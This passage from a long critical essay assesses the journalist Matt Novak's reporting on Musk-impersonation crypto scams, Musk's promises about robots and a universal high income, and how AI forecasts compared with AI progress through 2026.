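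The article contains at least one small error. It dates Landreth's book about the group to 1984, but the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Buff to ‘Favorite Felon’* reported in April 1985 that the book had come out that month.

Landreth was homeless when Novak met him in 2016, while Chris had a family and a job in computing. Novak suggests that Landreth's life went differently because he was four years older than Chris and was therefore prosecuted as an adult. That may be true, but comparing two people can't separate the effect of the prosecution from everything else that happened to them.

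### Records requests and the fake Elon Musks

Novak got the FBI's hacker files through a Freedom of Information Act request, but such requests can also fail. On 28 December 2014, while researching Hill, he asked the FBI for its files on James Schafer, the leader of a New York cult that revered *Think and Grow Rich*. The FBI replied that it had destroyed potentially relevant records on 29 December. Novak treated this as a bizarre coincidence.

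In 2025 he used a request to investigate a current fraud. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Fans Are Still Losing Ridiculous Amounts of Money to Crypto* reproduces 22 complaints that victims or their relatives sent to the FTC about cryptocurrency scammers who had posed as Musk or used his image. The reported losses range from $349 to $225,000 and total about $900,000. Half of the victims lost less than $20,000. He calls the complaints a sample and does not give the total number received or the total loss across all of them.

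The request followed an earlier one. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Fans Are Losing So Much Money to Crypto Scams* drew on 247 complaints filed between February and October 2024, in which the largest reported loss was $700,000. The 247 are everything the site obtained and the 22 are a selection, so readers cannot tell from the two numbers whether the fraud was growing or shrinking.

Printing the complaints at length lets readers see how the scams work. During a SpaceX launch, some victims saw a fake video of Musk promising to double any cryptocurrency they sent. Others joined a chat group run by a "professor" and watched invented profits build up on a fake trading site. When they tried to withdraw the money, the scammers demanded a fee.

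According to the article's summary, a Florida man lost $225,000 to a fake livestream, but he wrote in his complaint that he had sent about $75,000 that way. He later lost most of the rest to a man who claimed to work for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and promised to recover the first payment.

Both articles acknowledge that Gizmodo could not verify any individual story because the FTC had removed names and other personal details. AARP's *Criminals Are Using Elon Musk’s Image to Promote Bogus Investments, Fake Products* supports the general pattern by quoting a named victim, a Texan who lost more than $300,000 and was also told to pay a fee before he could withdraw his money.

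Fortune's *‘Please help,’ beg those who lost $2 million to fake Elon Musks* (2021) had already taken this approach, quoting victims' complaints, including one from a person who sent 30,000 dogecoins to a site that promised to return ten times as many. The headline figure came from the FTC, which counted more than $2 million in reported losses to Musk impersonators over about six months from October 2020. The four largest losses in Gizmodo's 2024 article total about $2.1 million. At least some victims were now losing far more than a single transfer, probably because a fake trading site can keep taking money for months.

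The typical victim's age is less clear. The 2024 article says most victims appeared to be elderly, and 13 of the 22 people in the 2025 sample were 60 or older. In 2021, however, the FTC found that people aged 20 to 49 were over five times more likely than older people to report losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams of all kinds. Musk's name may attract older people, or victims' ages may have changed since 2021. Gizmodo may also have favoured older people in its selection because their stories are often the most distressing.

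## Covering today's technology promises

Flying cars gave Novak an early example of a failed prediction that companies were still promoting. He told June in 2012 that they had felt inevitable to many young people after the Second World War, since the country had gone from the horse and buggy to the Moon in less than a century. He said that "vaporware companies", which announce products and never deliver them, still issued press releases every year, but he did not expect average people to be in flying cars any time soon, and fourteen years later they still aren't.

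Novak's later reporting covers promoters who still have something to sell, unlike the artists and editors behind the old comics and magazines he collected, so he often asks who gains if people believe a prediction. Most of this work is in Gizmodo, where he was writing again by 2024, and much of it is about Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX.

### The end of work

Musk says AI and humanoid robots, including Tesla's Optimus, will make work optional and money unnecessary. When someone on X asked him in 2025 how people would live once robots had taken their jobs, he promised a "universal high income", with the best medical care, food, housing and transport for everyone.

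Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Most Ridiculous Lie* (2025) compared this promise with older ones. Novak very probably wrote the article, since it quotes the 1959 *Parade* article on robots that he had used in his *Jetsons* recaps, and he later cited the Gizmodo piece as something "we" had written. Its other main example is the newsreader Walter Cronkite, who told CBS viewers in 1967 that a government report projected a 30-hour week and month-long holidays by 2000. The writer also noted that Tesla has a lot to gain from the idea that robots will be everywhere, and asked who would own them.

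Musk promises that robots will do all the work and that people will gain leisure, and the history counts more heavily against the second claim. Machines improved enormously after 1967 but the 30-hour week did not arrive, which is good evidence that automation does not automatically bring leisure. It is much weaker evidence against the first claim, because the machines of the 1960s took over only particular tasks, while Musk is describing one that could take over all of them.

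Novak returned to the subject in August 2026, when Musk posted a graph with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The bars grew from July 2023 to July 2026, but nothing on the graph showed what they measured. In *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means* (Novak, 2026), he looked for the original, much as he would with an old magazine picture. He found a nearly identical graph posted by the investor Paul Graham, who suggested that it showed one company's revenue. Someone replying to Graham had apparently added the joke caption in Musk's version.

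In the same article, Novak conceded that Musk is "not necessarily wrong in the broadest sense" about AI changing the world. He objected to the specifics, such as Musk's claim that money won't matter in 2036. He linked the promise of abundance to an April 2008 Paleofuture post about a 1969 forecast of little work and big pay in the year 2000.

Novak made the argument most fully on 25 August 2026, after Musk shared a long post about ancient Rome. According to the post, the number of citizens receiving free grain rose from 40,000 in 73 BC to 320,000 in 46 BC, the grain made people dependent, and Rome could not keep paying for it once conquest stopped bringing in money. Musk commented that the Romans had "faced the same issues". Novak replied that it is inconsistent to object to free bread now while promising that everything will be free in the future.

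He then argued that the promise would fail even if the robots worked, because only politics can create a universal income. Work in 2026 is automated to a degree that would astonish an American of 1826, yet it took governments to create Medicare, Medicaid and food aid. He also asked why anyone should trust Musk to deliver such a society. Musk was reportedly planning to spend about $200 million on Republican candidates in the midterm elections, and about 4 million people had lost their food aid in a year because of Republican budget legislation.

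The charge of inconsistency holds for only one of the two complaints Musk shared, the one about dependency. He could answer the complaint about cost by saying that robots would produce the goods almost for nothing, whereas Rome relied on taxpayers and conquered provinces. He has no such answer on dependency, because a person living on the output of robots depends on whoever distributes it, just as a Roman did. This inconsistency has no bearing on whether Tesla can build the robot.

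Musk has partly conceded the point about politics by proposing a government programme, though a very vague one. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that he wants the federal government to send regular cheques to every citizen, and he told the editor of The Economist that the Treasury would print the money. Fortune (2026) noted that he gave no details of how the income would work when he raised it in 2024, and Novak pointed out that Congress would have to pass a law.

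However, Musk doesn't always mention the government. When New York's mayor planned five city-run supermarkets that would sell food for 30 per cent less than private grocers, Musk replied that AI and robots would deliver free goods instead. Novak's objection fully applies to that reply.

Novak's only evidence about the robots themselves is Musk's statement in January 2025 that Tesla would build about 10,000 of them by the end of the year. Novak counts this among Musk's failed predictions but doesn't say how many Tesla built. Other writers give stronger evidence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that no humanoid robot now in use comes anywhere near 1 per cent of a person's productivity. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, reported in October that Boston Dynamics, one of the best-known robot makers, expected to begin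 large-scale production but had not yet done so. Musk promised an "age of abundance" again in late September, according to Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*.

### Sympathy for machines

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned users from repeatedly being cruel to them. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, supported the rule although he does not believe the models are conscious. He argued that models learn from their interactions with people, so it makes sense to give them good ones. Musk agreed with the rule and wrote that cruelty to "something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok".

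In *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, Novak (2026) compared this sympathy with Musk's record in government. Musk had led the cost-cutting body DOGE, which helped remove about 300,000 federal employees and dissolved the foreign aid agency USAID. Novak cited an estimate that 700,000 people had died because the agency closed. He also quoted a recent post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Novak took the post to mean that Musk does not think saving humanity is important. He was attacking Musk's values and did not estimate how likely such a future is.

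Musk defended the cuts as savings, so he would presumably reject the word "cruel". But the contrast is fair, because someone who worries about pain in a chatbot might be expected to worry at least as much about people who lose their food and medicine. Novak's claim that Musk misread Levie is less convincing. Levie was writing about training data and Musk about pain, but they could support the same rule for different reasons.

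The article is much weaker on the technology itself. Novak says AI cannot feel pain, "no matter what anyone tells you", and his only stated reason is that machines do not have souls. Philosophers still disagree about whether a machine could have experiences, and he does not engage with them. He compares insulting a chatbot to swearing at a television, which cannot hear the viewer. But a chatbot takes in the words and responds to them, so the comparison does not settle whether it can feel anything. The comparison better supports his other point, that constant abuse can harm the person doing it and change how they treat others. That reason for discouraging cruelty would hold whether or not machines feel anything, and so would Levie's.

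### Whether chatbots can discover anything

Novak made his clearest mistake about AI in July 2025. Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber, had told the hosts of the podcast *All-In* that he had got "pretty damn close" to breakthroughs in quantum physics by talking to chatbots, chiefly Musk's Grok, which he called "vibe physics". Novak responded in Gizmodo with *Billionaires Convince Themselves AI Chatbots Are Close to Making New Scientific Discoveries*. His doubts about Kalanick were sensible, because Kalanick was an amateur and admitted on the same programme that Grok could not come up with a new idea.

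Novak wrote that anyone who understands large language models, the systems behind chatbots, knows that they "can't achieve new ways of thinking" because they only put words together in the most statistically likely way. Mind Matters' *Is the tech media becoming more skeptical of AI boosterism?* quoted this passage with approval. The site belongs to a centre that promotes belief in human exceptionalism.

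The claim is now out of date. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds more important problems by October. Gizmodo covered some of the later results. In *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, Pearl (2026) described OpenAI's announcement in late October that its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and resolved the Kakeya conjecture.

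Novak wrongly treated a description of how a model produces text as a limit on what the text can contain. A model can build a new proof one likely word at a time. The history of hype could not have settled the question either, because an unreliable person can still be right about where things are going. Kalanick had wondered what professional researchers might do with the same tools, and his question now seems more reasonable than Novak's answer to it.

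OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched GPT-5 in August 2025 by comparing it to a PhD-level expert in anything. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine*, which cannot be attributed to Novak with certainty, tested it by asking how many American states have the letter R in their names. The chatbot gave the right number, 21, but its list wrongly included Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota. It gave in when falsely told that Vermont and Oregon have no R, but held firm on Alaska, which has none.

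Novak acknowledged the usual defence, that language models process text in chunks called tokens rather than as individual letters, and accepted that many people find the tools useful. The test refutes the claim "expert in anything", but it is a poor guide to the best a model can do, as models' results in mathematics showed the following year.

### The metaverse or the internet

Also in August 2025, Novak argued that the metaverse was a better comparison for AI than the internet of the 1990s. The metaverse was a planned network of shared virtual worlds, and Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 because it expected people to spend much of their time there. Most people stayed away, which proved the doubters right. The choice of comparison matters because the early internet is the standard example of a technology whose doubters were wrong.

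Novak's comparison has failed in terms of demand, because the metaverse never had customers on anything like the scale that AI has. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected workers to be using AI for about 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

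The comparison is stronger for the wider economy. Todd, who is enthusiastic about AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Marcus quotes a report on San Francisco Federal Reserve productivity estimates that look poor beside those of the dot-com years, so on this measure AI is behind the internet of the 1990s. Investors could also lose a lot of money, but that would not make AI another metaverse, since people kept using the internet after many internet companies collapsed around 2000.

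Novak does praise some uses of AI. In July 2025 he wrote in Gizmodo that Apple understood the limits of AI better than most companies, and that September he praised the live translation in its AirPods earphones. His judgment seems to depend on the size of the promise. Users can test the translation in a minute by talking to someone who speaks another language, but nobody can check a promise to abolish work until the promised date, and the promoter may have changed the date by then.

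### Musk's dates and other people's

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. That did not happen, and on 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, says that Musk essentially repeated the old forecast with a later date. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars both times and got no reply.

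The two forecasts differ slightly, though. The new one leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it requires AI to beat people at every digital task, which may be harder than being smarter overall. If they are close enough to compare, Musk's new date means the first forecast was at least two years too early. The new forecast has not been settled yet.

Marcus also complained that technology reporters rarely check Musk's record or ask whether his predictions help Tesla's share price. Novak does check it, and Musk's history of missed dates justifies the effort. But it is hard to know what to conclude from a missed date, because doubters' predictions have also been badly wrong.

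Todd compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of actual progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054.

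Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, the same month Novak mocked billionaires for expecting discoveries. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd judged that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well. Todd is not neutral, since he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he counts his own misses, most of which were too cautious.

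Two other scorecards fit this pattern. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, counting four misses among the five well-known predictions it had settled by August 2026, including Musk's for 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the project is anonymous. It also judges each forecast by a fixed date, so a prediction that comes true a few months late counts as wrong.

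Together, these results suggest doubting the date a promoter gives without assuming that the promised advance will never happen. Novak does this with robots, which he expects to be useful one day, but he did not do it with scientific discovery.

### Accurate and passionate

Novak's writing about Musk is openly political. In his article on free bread, he moves from Optimus to food aid and the midterm elections, and in the one on Anthropic's rule, he calls Musk arguably the cruellest of America's technology oligarchs. A reader could reasonably suspect that Novak judges the technology by Musk's politics.

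Novak had answered this kind of objection in his January 2023 farewell post on Gizmodo. He argued that respectable newspapers could not plainly state some things that were "objectively true", such as that Musk was an oligarch making billions from the government. He thought Gizmodo succeeded because it could. He wrote that no one had ever called him unbiased, but he hoped people could call him accurate and passionate.

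This is a good answer to a complaint about tone, and it gives readers a fair standard for judging him. His reporting on Musk's statements mostly meets it, because he quotes the posts and links to them. His claims about what AI is or can do are less reliable, and his blunt style makes the difference hard to see. He writes that machines cannot feel pain as confidently as he writes that Musk missed a target, but he has evidence only for the claim about Musk.

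An account of Musk's broken promises could be accurate in every sentence and still be lopsided if it passes quickly over what the promoters got right. Novak concedes in part of one sentence that Musk may be broadly correct about AI.

One can doubt Musk's universal high income without sharing Novak's politics. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) opposes it on free-market grounds, arguing that AI will not put everyone out of work and that the damage would come from paying people large sums to stay at home. Unlike Reason, Novak would like a stronger safety net, but neither believes Musk's version of the future.
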